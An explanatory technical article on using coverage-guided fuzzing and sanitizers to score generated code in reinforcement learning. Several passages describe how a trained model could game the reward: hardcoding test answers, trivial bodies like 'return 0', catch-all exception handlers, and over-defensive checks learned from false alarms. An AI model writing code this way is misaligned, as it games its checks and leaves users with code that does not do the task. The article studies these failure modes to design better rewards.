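# Coverage-guided fuzzing and sanitizers as reward checks for generated code

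## Fuzzers, sanitizers and rewards

A fuzzer tests software automatically by running it on a very large number of generated inputs and saving the ones that make it fail. A coverage-guided fuzzer makes new inputs by mutating old ones and keeps those that reach code that no earlier input reached. Engineers usually combine fuzzers with sanitizers, which are checks that the compiler inserts into the program. Each sanitizer reports one class of error, such as an access outside an array, as it happens. Security teams have used the two together for more than a decade, mostly on C and C++ software such as browsers and media libraries.

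Fuzzers and sanitizers could also help train language models to write code. This kind of training needs a score for every program the model produces, and there are too many programs for people to read. A fuzzer with sanitizers can supply part of that score, because a program that crashes on a valid input is faulty whatever its task.

### Reinforcement learning from automatic checks

A language model writes a program piece by piece, sampling each piece from probabilities determined by its weights, so two programs written for the same task description usually differ. Reinforcement learning uses these differences to train the model. For each task, the training system samples a group of programs, say eight, and runs an automatic check on each. Each sampled program is called a rollout, and the score it gets from the check is its reward. The system then adjusts the weights to make rollouts with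 higher rewards more probable and those with lower rewards less probable.

In a common version of the method, "better" means better than the group average. If the rewards are r₁ to r₈ and their mean is m, the update pushes the probability of rollout i up or down in proportion to rᵢ − m. Suppose two of the eight programs pass and score 1, while six fail and score 0. The mean is 0.25, so each passing program gets a push of +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update, so a check is useful for training only while it gives the model's programs different rewards.

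The commonest check for code is a fixed test suite: a list of inputs with the expected output for each. Take the task of returning the largest of n whole numbers, where n is at least 1, and suppose the suite holds the lists (3, 1, 2), (7) and (4, 9, 9), with the answers 3, 7 and 9. A model might write this in C:

```c
int largest(const int *a, size_t n) {
    int best = a[0];
    for (size_t i = 1; i <= n; i++)
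        if (a[i] > best) best = a[i];
    return best;
}
```

The loop condition should be `i < n`. As written, the loop also reads `a[n]`, one place past the end of the list. If that memory holds zero, as it often does in a freshly started program, the function gives the right answer on all three tests and earns the full reward. But for the list (−5, −2, −9) it would return 0, which is not in the list.

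A finite test suite lets some wrong programs through. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because each update raises the probability of any program that passes, whatever the reason. A function that compares its input with the three lists in the suite and returns the stored answers would also score 1, and a model that can see or guess the tests may learn to write such functions. More tests help, but someone has to work out the expected output for each. A fuzzer can generate unlimited new inputs, but it doesn't supply the expected outputs.

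### The fuzzing loop

Michał Zalewski released American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, in November 2013, and it soon became the standard coverage-guided fuzzer. Volunteers started AFL++, a maintained fork first released in June 2019. Google's OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for open-source projects, switched from AFL to AFL++ in January 2021. The other widely used tool, libFuzzer, is part of LLVM, the open-source project behind the C and C++ compiler Clang. By March 2015, libFuzzer had found bugs in software outside LLVM. Its original developers have since moved to a newer fuzzer, Centipede, but LLVM still fixes important bugs in libFuzzer.

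AFL usually launches the program under test and feeds it a file. libFuzzer works inside a single process and needs a harness, a small function that receives an array of bytes and passes it to the code under test. For `largest`, the harness would split the bytes into four-byte integers, copy them into an array of exactly the right size and call the function. LLVM's documentation page *libFuzzer* says a harness should be fast, tolerate any input and behave as deterministically as possible, because the fuzzer will call it many times in the same process.

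The loop then runs as follows.

1. **Seed.** The engineer supplies a seed corpus, the inputs from which the fuzzer starts. For a graphics library these might be a few small image files. libFuzzer can start from nothing, at a loss of efficiency when the code expects complex, structured input.
2. **Mutate.** The fuzzer picks an input from the corpus and alters it. AFL flips bits, adds to or subtracts from numbers, writes in boundary values such as zero or the largest integer, deletes or duplicates blocks of bytes, and splices two inputs together. Most of these changes require no knowledge of the input format.
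3. **Run.** The fuzzer executes the program on the altered input.
4. **Record coverage.** Counters that the compiler placed in the program show which branches the run took. AFL counts how often the run crossed each edge, meaning each jump from one block of code to another, and sorts the count into one of eight bands: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. A loop that turns five times looks the same as one that turns six times, but fifty turns count as something new.
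5. **Keep.** If the run crossed a new edge, or an old edge in a new band, the input joins the corpus and becomes material for later mutation. Otherwise the fuzzer discards it.
6. **Save crashes.** If the run crashed, the fuzzer writes the input to disk, so that anyone can repeat the failure. libFuzzer stops there by default, while AFL carries on.

Without a crash the loop has no natural end. The user sets a limit on time or on the number of runs.

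A toy program in the libFuzzer documentation shows the value of step 5. The program crashes only if the input begins with "HI!", and it checks the three characters one at a time in nested conditions. Blind guessing would hit the right three bytes about once in 16.8 million tries (256³). A coverage-guided fuzzer can find them one at a time. An input that starts with H enters a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it, and later mutations of that input only have to find the I. In LLVM's log, coverage grows at runs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696, and then the program crashes. By default, libFuzzer also intercepts comparisons in the program and uses the compared values to guide mutations, which helps here too.

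Coverage can guide a fuzzer toward a valid input only if partial progress reaches new branches. Some file formats include a checksum, a number computed from the rest of the file, and a program that verifies it rejects any file whose checksum doesn't match. A nearly correct checksum opens no new branch, so coverage can't show that the fuzzer is getting closer. Engineers commonly turn off this verification in the build they fuzz.

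### What the sanitizers detect

Coverage guidance brings the program to unusual states, but a bug there may have no visible effect. For example, `largest` reads outside its array on every input, including the three tests, yet an ordinary build seldom crashes. Reading outside an array is undefined behaviour in C, which means the language standard sets no result and the compiler may do anything. In practice, the program usually reads whatever bytes are there and continues with a plausible value.

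AddressSanitizer aborts the program when this read occurs. Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues introduced the tool, developed at Google, in *AddressSanitizer* (2012) and reported that it had already found over 300 previously unknown bugs in the Chromium browser. The security firm Trail of Bits describes its two building blocks in *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024): shadow memory, a separate region that holds data about the program's own memory, and redzones, strips of memory between objects that the program must not access.

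One shadow byte describes eight bytes of program memory. A value of 0 means the program may touch all eight, a value k from 1 to 7 means it may touch only the first k, and a negative value means it may touch none. Before each read or write that remains after the compiler's optimisations, the inserted code finds the shadow byte by dividing the address by eight, rounding down, and adding a fixed offset. For an access smaller than eight bytes, the code then adds the size of the access to the address's position within its group of eight, and aborts if the shadow value is non-zero and less than this sum.

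For example, the list (3, 1, 2) is stored as three four-byte integers in twelve bytes of allocated memory. The first eight bytes have shadow value 0. Only the first four of the next eight bytes belong to the list, so that group has shadow value 4. Reading `a[2]`, at position 0 of the second group, gives 0 + 4 = 4, which does not exceed 4, so the program continues. Reading `a[3]`, at position 4, gives 4 + 4 = 8, which exceeds 4, so the program prints a heap-buffer-overflow report for a four-byte read and exits with an error code. The C function that returned 3 in the ordinary build fails in the sanitizer build on the first non-empty list it receives, so the fuzzer doesn't need to find a list of negative numbers.

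A replacement for the standard memory allocator creates the redzones by surrounding every allocation with at least 32 forbidden bytes, and the compiler adds similar strips around local and global variables. When the program frees memory, the replacement marks the whole block as forbidden and quarantines it before reuse, so that a later access through an old pointer also triggers a report. LLVM's current *AddressSanitizer* documentation also lists double frees and uses of a local variable after its function has returned as detectable errors. AddressSanitizer misses some errors, such as an access that overshoots the redzone and lands inside another valid object. False alarms on correct programs should be very rare, though the documentation makes an exception for one optional group of checks on containers such as C++ vectors, which can misfire when only part of the program is instrumented.

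UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer needs no shadow memory for its basic checks. The compiler inserts a test beside each risky operation to check, for example, that a divisor isn't zero, a pointer isn't null, or a sum fits its type. LLVM's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer* gives the example of adding 1 to 2,147,483,647, the largest value of a 32-bit signed integer. An ordinary build often produces a large negative number and keeps running, while the instrumented program reports that the type cannot represent the result.

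A reward based on this sanitizer depends heavily on whether its reports are fatal and which checks are enabled. For most checks, the program prints a report and continues, so a fuzzer that counts only crashes would record a clean run unless the build options make the report fatal. The sanitizer can also check for behaviour that is legal in C but often unintended, such as overflow of an unsigned integer, which the standard defines as wrapping round. Hash functions rely on that wrapping. LLVM leaves the unsigned check out of the standard "undefined" group, and a training system that enabled it and made it fatal would penalise correct programs.

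MemorySanitizer detects uses of memory that a program allocated but never initialised. Stepanov and Serebryany, in *MemorySanitizer*, describe a shadow memory that records whether each bit has a defined value. When the program copies a value, it also copies the shadow bits without triggering a report, because correct programs often copy partly initialised structures. MemorySanitizer reports an error when an undefined value affects what the program does. LLVM's *MemorySanitizer* documentation lists, among other cases, a conditional branch that depends on such a value and a memory access through an uninitialised pointer. Its sample program allocates ten integers, sets only one and then branches on another. All the code, including libraries, has to be instrumented. If an uninstrumented library fills a buffer, the shadow bits may still mark it as uninitialised, which can cause a false alarm.

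ThreadSanitizer looks for data races. HPC Wiki's *ThreadSanitizer* defines a data race as two or more threads accessing the same memory without synchronisation, with at least one of them writing. The tool records recent accesses to each memory location, along with the locks and other events that order the threads' work. It reports two conflicting accesses when no such event separates them. In the example in LLVM's *ThreadSanitizer*, one thread sets a global variable to 42 while the main thread sets it to 43, so the final value depends on timing. Single-threaded programs can't have data races, so this sanitizer is irrelevant to many short coding tasks.

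Clang can combine AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer in one build, which is the usual choice for fuzzing. MemorySanitizer and ThreadSanitizer each need a separate build without AddressSanitizer. All four slow the program down, but by very different amounts.

### The crash oracle

A test oracle decides whether an observed behaviour is right or wrong. In a fixed test suite, the expected outputs are the oracle. A fuzzer has no expected outputs to compare with, and fuzzing has had this problem from the start. Barton Miller, who coined the word "fuzz" for a class project at the University of Wisconsin in 1988, had random input sent to Unix utilities and counted a utility as failing only if it crashed or hung. Between 25 and 33 percent of the utilities his team tested failed.

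A crash oracle is a modern form of the same rule. It treats crashes and sanitizer reports as failures, and in some set-ups hangs as well. *Automated Test-Case Generation* (Gurfinkel, 2020), a set of university slides, lists "do not crash!" first among the generic oracles and notes that it is easy to check but often uninformative or too late. The list also includes memory misuse and data races. Sanitizers make these failures show up earlier and more specifically.

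None of these rules depends on the task. Reading past the end of an array is an error in both an image decoder and a chess program, because the rule comes from the definition of the C language. One crash oracle can therefore grade solutions to thousands of unrelated tasks without anyone having to write expected outputs.

The crash oracle still needs a description of the valid input, even though it doesn't need one of the right output. In the task above, the list always has at least one number. If the harness passes an empty list, even a correct `largest` reads `a[0]`, AddressSanitizer aborts, and the program loses its reward because of a fault in the harness. Some software also stops on purpose when it receives invalid input, and LLVM advises against using libFuzzer on such libraries.

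The drawback of this generality is that a crash oracle can pass programs that don't do their task, such as a function `largest` whose whole body is `return 0;`. The function reads no memory and cannot overflow, so fuzzing will never make it crash. But it lacks semantic correctness, the property of doing what the task asked for every valid input. A faulty program that the check lets through is called a miss. A reward based only on the crash oracle would rank this function above the version with the faulty loop, even though that version is one character away from a correct solution.

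Fuzzing is also more work than running three tests, because the training system has to compile every rollout with instrumentation and execute it hundreds or thousands of times. How far can finding crashes substitute for checking that a program does what was asked, and how much computation does fuzzing add to each reward?

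## How a fuzzing run is turned into a reward

A fuzzing run produces a log and perhaps some saved inputs, but reinforcement learning needs one number per rollout. To get that number, the training system compiles the program with sanitizers, links it to a harness, loads a seed corpus, fuzzes up to a fixed limit, replays any crashes and converts the result into a score. Correct programs will fail if the harness is badly written, and a badly chosen scoring formula can give a higher score to a program that does nothing than to one that is missing a single check.

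### One task, four programs

Suppose the task is to read a field from a message. The first byte of the message gives the field's length, from 0 to 255, and the field follows. The function must copy the field into a 64-byte buffer and return its length. If the field is longer than 64 bytes, or the message ends before the field does, the function must return −1. Program A is correct:

```c
int read_field(const uint8_t *msg, size_t n, uint8_t *out) {
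    if (n < 1) return -1;
    size_t len = msg[0];
    if (len > 64 || len > n - 1) return -1;
    memcpy(out, msg + 1, len);
    return (int)len;
}
```

The test suite has five messages. Four hold fields of 1, 5, 20 and 40 bytes. The last ends partway through its field, so its expected answer is −1.

Program B leaves out the check `len > 64`. It passes every test, but a field of 65 bytes or more overflows the buffer. Program C consists of `return -1;` and passes only the test with the broken message, for a score of 0.2. Program D copies at most 63 bytes, as if the buffer needed room for the zero that ends a C string, but still returns the full length. A field of exactly 64 bytes therefore loses its last byte. No test has a field that long, so D passes all five.

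### Building and running the check

Any string of bytes is a legitimate message here, because the task also defines the answer for malformed ones. The harness can therefore be very short:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    uint8_t *out = calloc(64, 1);
    read_field(data, size, out);
    free(out);
    return 0;
}
```

The buffer has exactly 64 bytes, so AddressSanitizer's forbidden zone starts right behind it. Two commands then build and run the check:

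```
clang -g -O1 -fsanitize=fuzzer,address,undefined \
      -fno-sanitize-recover=undefined harness.c rollout.c -o check
./check -seed=1 -runs=20000 -max_len=512 -timeout=2 new/ seeds/
```

The option beginning with `-fno` makes UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports fatal. The second command limits the run to 20,000 executions and each input to 512 bytes. It names two directories because, according to LLVM, libFuzzer writes every new input it keeps into the first one. If all rollouts shared one seed directory, each would start with the inputs found by earlier ones, and a program's score would depend on when it was tested. Each rollout therefore gets its own empty `new/` directory, and `seeds/` stays unchanged.

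Seeds and length limits can determine whether the fuzzer finds B's fault. B overflows only if the first byte is at least 65 and that many bytes follow, so the input must have at least 66 bytes. With `-max_len=65`, the fuzzer would never find the fault, however many runs it made. libFuzzer also tries short inputs first and lengthens them gradually, which uses up time when the budget is small. A good seed would be a 200-byte message whose first byte is 64. The field then fits exactly and 135 spare bytes follow it, so changing the first byte to any value from 65 to 199 makes B overflow.

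### Crashes caused by the harness

Most tasks limit their input, and the harness has to respect those limits. With thousands of tasks in the training set, a language model will probably have to write the limits into code for each one. This is fast enough to be practical. *SAFuzz* (2026), a fuzzing system for generated code, usually took less than 20 seconds per problem to produce a harness, including repairs. Getting the limits right is harder than producing the harness quickly.

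The best evidence on accuracy comes from open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen uses language models to write harnesses for functions deep inside these libraries. In *FalseCrashReducer*, Amusuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran it on 1,555 functions from 336 projects, fuzzing each harness for five minutes. The unmodified system produced 5,080 crashes, and its own analysis marked 3,583 of them, or 71 percent, as false alarms.

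In one of their examples, a generated harness calls `crxDecodePlane`, a function in the camera image library LibRaw. The function takes a pointer and treats the data there as a complete image object, which other parts of the library build first. The harness instead passed a block of 0 to 2,048 random bytes. The function used those bytes as the object's contents and read invalid memory. AddressSanitizer is right to report the read, but the error is in the harness.

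Other generators have had similar trouble. *CKGFuzzer* (2024) found 199 distinct crashes and attributed 168 to harnesses that misused the library, such as by passing a string of uncontrolled length to code with a fixed buffer. Its analysis counted doubtful cases as misuse, though a manual check of a tenth of them found no mistakes. *FuzzAgent* (2026) reports false-alarm rates from 94 to almost 100 percent for three earlier generators. These rates probably overstate the problem for short training tasks, because the task descriptions state their limits, while a library function's requirements are often unwritten.

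Better instructions can improve harnesses without preventing many crashes. Amusuo and colleagues added an agent that first studies each function and lists what its caller must do: how to construct the arguments, their allowed ranges, how they relate to each other (such as a pointer and its length), and which functions to call before and after. The share of harnesses that met every listed condition, as judged by a language model, rose from 38.9 to 63.1 percent, but the number of crashes fell only from 5,080 to 4,835. In a sample of 20 remaining crashes, 12 came from another function the harness called, and 4 from code deeper in the call chain.

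The alternative is to sort the crashes afterwards. A second agent in the same study asked whether each crash could occur when the software runs from its normal entry points, and it rejected 57 to 65 percent of the crashes that the previous step had attributed to the program. The researchers reviewed 20 of its analyses by hand and found only 10 reliable. When they repeated the analysis three times on 200 crashes, it reached the same conclusion each time for 68 percent. That may be acceptable for an engineer who will look at the report anyway, but in a reward, the same crash would sometimes make a program lose its score and sometimes not. *FuzzAgent* did considerably better, with 26 false alarms among 128 reported bugs. Twelve of those arose because the agent failed to find the library's rules of use in the documentation.

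For a training task, it is better to build the limits into the harness. There are three ways to do this:

- The harness can discard inputs outside the limits. A sample harness from rust-fuzz, the project behind Rust's main fuzzing tools, skips any bytes that aren't valid UTF-8 text before it calls a URL parser. This is simple, but if few random inputs are valid, most of the budget goes to waste.
- The harness can construct valid inputs from the fuzzer's bytes. For a list of 1 to 100 numbers, it can take the first byte modulo 100, add 1, and use the result as the length. Every run then tests something.
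- The task can define an answer for every input, as `read_field` does with −1. This removes the problem but changes what the model has to write.

False alarms can also teach the model to add unnecessary checks. If the harness for `largest` sometimes passes an empty list, a solution that starts with `if (n == 0) return 0;` avoids the crash that other correct solutions hit, so the update favours a check that the task never required. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) give this risk as their reason for keeping false alarms low. They say that repeated penalties on correct code would push the model toward over-defensive programs that do less of what the task requires.

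If a task comes with a known correct solution, the training system can fuzz that solution before training starts. A crash at this stage almost always means the harness is faulty. A harness that never reaches the code it should test won't produce a crash, so detecting it requires a separate check. FALCON, a system by Le and colleagues, runs attack scripts written by a language model and accepts a script's evidence only if the recorded execution shows that the script called the target. It also rejects scripts that replace the target with their own version. In one set of experiments, these and related rules excluded 11 percent of the scripts. A fuzzer's coverage counters can provide similar evidence, since they show whether a run entered the function under test.

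### Hangs, memory and leaks

A program that loops forever on a valid input has failed, whatever its task. If the check ignored hangs, a model could raise its reward by replacing a crash with an endless loop. However, a hang is hard to tell from a slow run. By default, libFuzzer lets a single input run for 1,200 seconds before it reports a timeout, which is far too long for a reward that should arrive within seconds. A very short limit would fail correct programs when the machine is busy or sanitizers slow them down. One reasonable limit is several times as long as a known solution takes on the largest valid input in the same instrumented build.

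Memory also needs a limit, and libFuzzer's default is 2,048 megabytes. If a program reads a message's length from a four-byte field and allocates that much memory before checking that the data is there, a twelve-byte message could make it request 4 gigabytes. Whether this is a fault depends on the task. A Trail of Bits guide to fuzzing Python code recommends skipping such allocation failures at first, because they are common and have little impact. A training system that follows this advice will miss a class of real faults but impose fewer doubtful penalties.

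A short program that never frees its memory can still give the right answer and exit, so a reward for such tasks should turn leak detection off. Leaks can still make the rollout fail, because the harness calls the function thousands of times in one process. If each call leaks a megabyte, the process reaches the default memory limit after about 2,000 calls. The training system can avoid this by running batches of inputs in fresh processes. libFuzzer has an experimental mode that does this, but by default that mode saves inputs that cause timeouts or exhaust memory and keeps running. A system that checks only whether the fuzzer stopped would count those timeouts and memory failures as passes.

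### Making the score repeatable

libFuzzer picks a new random seed for each run unless the user sets one. Two rollouts might both lack the length check and differ only in their variable names. With different random seeds and a small budget, one may crash and the other survive, and the update would then favour one set of names over the other. With a fixed seed, the two compile to the same instructions and the fuzzer goes through the same inputs. The budget should be a number of executions, because a limit in seconds lets a lightly loaded machine test more inputs than a busy one. A time limit is still useful as a backstop.

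Different programs fuzzed with the same random seed still get different inputs, because the fuzzer keeps inputs according to the branches they reach. To compare rollouts fairly, the training system can collect a set of inputs beforehand and run every rollout on it. libFuzzer supports this. When given a list of files, it runs the program on them without mutating anything. But a model may then learn to write code that handles only those inputs. Le and colleagues name this as a possible weakness of their training runs, which reused a fixed set of attack scripts. As a compromise, the system can run the shared inputs first and then fuzz with a random seed that is the same for all rollouts of a task but changes between training steps.

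Some crashes don't repeat. Meta (2025), which describes a benchmark for automatic security repairs, notes that samples crash inconsistently even in ARVO, a collection of more than 5,000 supposedly reproducible faults found by OSS-Fuzz. The training system should therefore rerun each saved input, preferably several times and in a fresh process. A fresh process matters because a program that keeps a running total in a global variable can be correct when it runs once, as the task intends, but overflow an array on the thousandth call. Discarding crashes that don't repeat removes these false alarms, but also some real faults, particularly data races.

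Deduplicating crashes matters only if the reward depends on the number of faults in a program. A fuzzer that keeps running after a crash may save hundreds of inputs that all reach the same bad line, and a penalty per saved input would measure how easy that line is to reach. *Orion* (2025), a system that automates fuzzing for engineers, groups crashes by their underlying bug and reduces each to a minimal input that still triggers it. With a pass-or-fail reward, the fuzzing run can skip the grouping and stop at the first reproducible crash.

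### Crashes in Java, Python and Rust

Java, Python and safe Rust check array accesses and stop with an error if one is out of bounds, so a crash oracle for these languages mainly detects unhandled errors.

For Java, the usual fuzzer is Jazzer, which is built on libFuzzer. It reports an uncaught exception together with the input that caused it. Of the three sample programs in OSS-Fuzz's *Add java-example project*, one fails an assertion, one throws an exception, and one triggers an AddressSanitizer report in C or C++ code called from Java. Jazzer also detects dangerous behaviour that wouldn't cause a crash by itself. JUG Switzerland's slides *Fuzzing Java with Jazzer* (2022) list injected operating-system commands and directory queries as examples. They also show Jazzer reproducing Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a popular logging library, though this required improvements made with hindsight.

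Atheris does the same job for Python. It calls the harness repeatedly until a crash or an exception occurs, according to Google's *What can Atheris do?*. But Python code also normally raises exceptions to reject bad input. Trail of Bits recommends catching the expected ones, such as `ValueError`, in the harness and leaving the rest uncaught. The list of expected exceptions becomes part of the task description. Correct programs fail if the list is too short, but if it includes `ValueError`, the check misses bugs that raise `ValueError` on valid input.

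A Rust program panics, or stops with an error message, when it indexes outside an array or meets a condition it can't handle, and the fuzzer counts this as a crash. Pollux, a blogger on Rust fuzzing, also lists integer overflow, unbounded recursion, crashes in code marked `unsafe`, direct calls that end the process, and functions that take too long. If a project has no `unsafe` code, the engineer can switch off the sanitizers, which roughly doubles the fuzzing speed, according to Trail of Bits' *cargo fuzz*.

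A crash check tends to add less to the tests in these languages than in C. The faulty loop in `largest` can pass all three of its tests in C, but the same loop in Python raises an `IndexError` on the first test. Fuzzing still helps find faults that need an unusual input, such as the panic on a long field in the Rust version of program B. A Python program can also avoid nearly every crash by wrapping its whole body in a handler that catches all exceptions and returns 0, without solving any more of the task.

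### Combining crashes with tests

Researchers also use crashes as rewards to train better fuzzers. The model then writes test inputs for somebody else's program and gets a higher reward when the program fails. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) describes several such systems. One, CovRL-Fuzz, rewards inputs that reach rarely visited code and penalises invalid ones. When the model writes the program being tested, a crash has to lower the reward, and coverage is only a means of finding crashes.

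Crash-freedom alone can't be the reward, since program C would get full marks. The obvious partner is the test suite. Let *tests* be the share of tests passed and let *crashfree* be 1 if the fuzzer found no repeatable crash and 0 otherwise. A weighted sum with weight w between 0 and 1 gives

reward = (1 − w) × tests + w × crashfree

and a product gives

reward = tests × crashfree.

Weighted sums are common. Le and colleagues use one with w = 0.5, although their second term comes from attack scripts rather than a coverage-guided fuzzer. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) adds a test-based score to a security score from static analysis, which inspects code without running it. The test-based score includes partial credit for code that only parses, runs or prints something, so the model gets some signal before it can solve whole tasks.

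For the four programs and w = 0.5, the two formulas give these rewards:

| Program | Tests | Crash-free | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: overflows on long fields | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C: rejects every message | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| D: drops the last byte of a 64-byte field | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the sum, C ranks above B, even though C does nothing useful and B needs one more condition to be correct. If a group of rollouts contained only these two, the update would make C more probable. The order depends on the weight w, because B scores 1 − w and C scores 0.2 + 0.8w. B ranks higher only when w is below 4/9. A program that fails every test without crashing still scores w.

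Masud and colleagues warn against sums for this reason, arguing that when several signals feed one reward, a secondary score should not be able to make up for failed execution. They recommend using test or execution results as a gate, which the product does. It cuts C's reward from 0.6 to 0.2 and gives zero to any program that passes no tests. But it doesn't rank B above C, because a single crash reduces B's reward to zero regardless of the tests it passed. The product also provides no learning signal when every rollout in a group either crashes or fails all its tests, since all the rewards are then zero.

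A softer version multiplies the test score by 1 − p after a crash, where p is the size of the penalty. With p = 0.5, A and D still score 1, B scores 0.5 and C scores 0.2. B now ranks above C, which gets no credit just for not crashing. Whether B should rank above C depends on the purpose. Someone training a model to write network software might well prefer a program that rejects everything to one that an attacker can exploit.

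All of these formulas need a rule for runs in which the fuzzer tested nothing. FALCON reports "no evidence" separately from "secure", but in training both earn the full security score, and only an observed violation lowers it. When the reward is a sum, this kind of rule can give credit to code that doesn't compile. Such a rollout passes no tests and produces no crash, so with w = 0.5 it would receive 0.5 unless the system handles compilation failures separately. It makes sense to base the rule on why nothing was tested. *crashfree* should be 0 if the rollout doesn't compile or lacks the required function, but if the harness is broken, the system should leave the crash term out for every rollout of that task.

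Program D scores 1 under every formula. The seed corpus contains a message with a 64-byte field, so the fuzzer runs D on the input that exposes its fault. D loses the last byte, but it returns 64 and stays inside its buffer, so the sanitizers report nothing. Adjusting w or p can't lower its score, because both scores in the formula are already 1. In a group with all four programs, training reinforces A and D equally, so the faulty program becomes more probable along with the correct one.

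## What a crash-free run proves: the theory

A fuzzer can run a faulty program on the input that exposes its fault and still report nothing, as happened with the program that drops the last byte of a 64-byte field. A clean run is therefore weaker evidence than a crash. The difference depends on the share of wrong programs that can crash, the fuzzer's chance of reaching the faulty case, and the errors that sanitizers can detect. Training a model with this check as a reward changes these factors.

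### Necessary but not sufficient

For most tasks, never crashing on valid input is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. A single such crash shows that a program is wrong, but a function that only returns 0 never crashes and still doesn't solve the task.

Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, put this in more general terms. They compare a test oracle with the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. If D is the real oracle, G is the ground truth and a is an observed behaviour, then

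- D is *sound* if D accepts a only when G accepts a;
- D is *complete* if D accepts a whenever G accepts a.

A test oracle is unsound if it misses bugs and incomplete if it raises false alarms. In general, no oracle can be both sound and complete. With a good harness, the crash oracle is nearly complete but far from sound.

Barr and colleagues class crash detection as an implicit oracle, which relies on general knowledge such as "buffer overflows and segfaults are nearly always errors". This suits fuzzing because such a rule usually holds for every input, whereas an explicit specification tends to link particular inputs to particular outputs. A fuzzer can therefore generate an input that nobody anticipated, and the result can still be checked.

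Implicit oracles have exceptions. Barr and colleagues mention systems designed to find crashes, for which crashing may be acceptable or even desired. A coding task might require a program to abort when its configuration file is missing, and the harness would have to avoid counting that abort as a failure.

Sanitizer reports raise a harder case. Suppose the task is to return the position of the first occurrence of `key` in a list of n numbers, or n if the key is absent:

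```c
size_t find(const int *a, size_t n, int key) {
    size_t i = 0;
    while (a[i] != key && i < n) i++;
    return i;
}
```

The loop's two conditions are in the wrong order. If the key is absent, the loop reads `a[n]`, past the end of the list, before it checks `i < n`. It stops at n whether or not the value there equals the key, so an ordinary build will almost always return the right answer, while a build with AddressSanitizer aborts at the read.

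The program is still wrong by the C standard because the read is undefined behaviour, and it could crash even without a sanitizer if the list ended at the edge of accessible memory. Someone training a model to write C will probably want to penalise it. But the example shows that a clean sanitizer run is necessary for correctness only if "correct" includes following the rules of the language.

### How much a clean run raises the odds

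Suppose that 700 of 1,000 programs are correct and 300 are wrong, and that 20 percent of the wrong ones, or 60 programs, can crash, meaning that some valid input triggers a crash or a sanitizer report. If the fuzzer finds the fault in 90 percent of those 60, it catches 54. Assuming for now that there are no false alarms, the other 946 programs have clean runs. Of those, 700 are correct, so a clean run raises the probability of correctness from 70 percent to only 74 percent.

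In general, let q be the share of programs that are correct, c the share of wrong programs that can crash, and d the share of those that the fuzzer catches. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(correct | clean run) = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − cd)).

With q = 0.7 and d = 0.9, the result depends heavily on c:

| Wrong programs that can crash (c) | Caught per 1,000 programs | Correct among clean runs |
|---|---|---|
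| 10% | 27 | 71.9% |
| 20% | 54 | 74.0% |
| 50% | 135 | 80.9% |
| 80% | 216 | 89.3% |
| 100% | 270 | 95.9% |

A better fuzzer can't make up for a low c. Even if the fuzzer caught all 60 programs in the original example that can crash, the share of correct programs among clean runs would rise only to 74.5 percent, because no amount of fuzzing would make the other 240 wrong programs crash.

The value of c depends on the language, the task, and which programs earlier checks have already removed. It should be high for C programs that manage their own buffers and low for Python programs that format text. When a test suite runs first, the relevant c is the share of crashing programs among the wrong programs that passed. Tests lower this share when they catch obvious crashes, but they can also raise it by removing programs with wrong outputs and leaving those whose memory errors cause no visible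 failure in an ordinary build.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 programs that pass the tests are correct. If c is 20 percent, a clean run raises the probability of correctness from 90 to 91.6 percent. If c is 80 percent, it raises it to 97 percent. Fuzzing therefore adds most when the tests are good at catching wrong answers but bad at catching memory errors.

A crash is much stronger evidence than a clean run, but even a low rate of false alarms weakens it considerably. If the harness in the first example wrongly failed 2 percent of correct programs, 14 correct programs would lose their reward along with the 54 programs that the fuzzer rightly caught. About a fifth of the programs that lost their reward would then be correct.

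The rarity of crashes also limits how much a model can learn from the crash term. In the first example, only 5.4 percent of rollouts crash. If the rollouts in a group of eight crashed independently, 64 percent of groups would have no crashes (0.946⁸), and the crash term would give all eight rollouts in those groups the same value. The real percentage is probably higher, because programs written for the same task tend to contain the same mistakes, which concentrates the crashes in fewer groups.

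### Faults the fuzzer doesn't reach

The 90 percent in this example hides a great deal of variation, since some faults show up on almost any input and others on very few. Suppose each input triggers a certain fault with probability p, independently of the other inputs. One input misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and n inputs all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

At 1,000 runs per second, a fuzzer tests 60,000 inputs in a minute. If one input in 10,000 triggers a fault, the fuzzer has only a 0.25 percent chance of missing it in that minute. If only one in a million does, the chance of missing it is about 94 percent, and the fuzzer would need around 3 million inputs, or 50 minutes, to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

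The same formula gives a bound on p after a clean run. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If p were larger than that, a clean run would have less than a 5 percent chance. So after 60,000 clean inputs, p is at most 0.00005, or one in 20,000, with 95 percent confidence.

The bound never reaches zero. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites Hamlet and Taylor's argument that even a year of fuzzing without a failure gives no confidence that a program is free of faults. Their argument is compatible with the bound, because a clean run can show that faults are rare among the fuzzer's inputs but not that the program has none.

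The value of p also depends on whether the inputs come from the fuzzer or from users. Böhme points out that such statistical claims hold only within the fuzzer's search space, the inputs it can generate. For the overflow in program B, a 65-byte limit on inputs makes p zero. Most fuzzers also don't vary the program's environment, such as the operating system or the date, so they won't find a fault that appears only on 29 February. Random mutation may almost never reach a fault that users trigger every day, such as one that depends on a particular file header.

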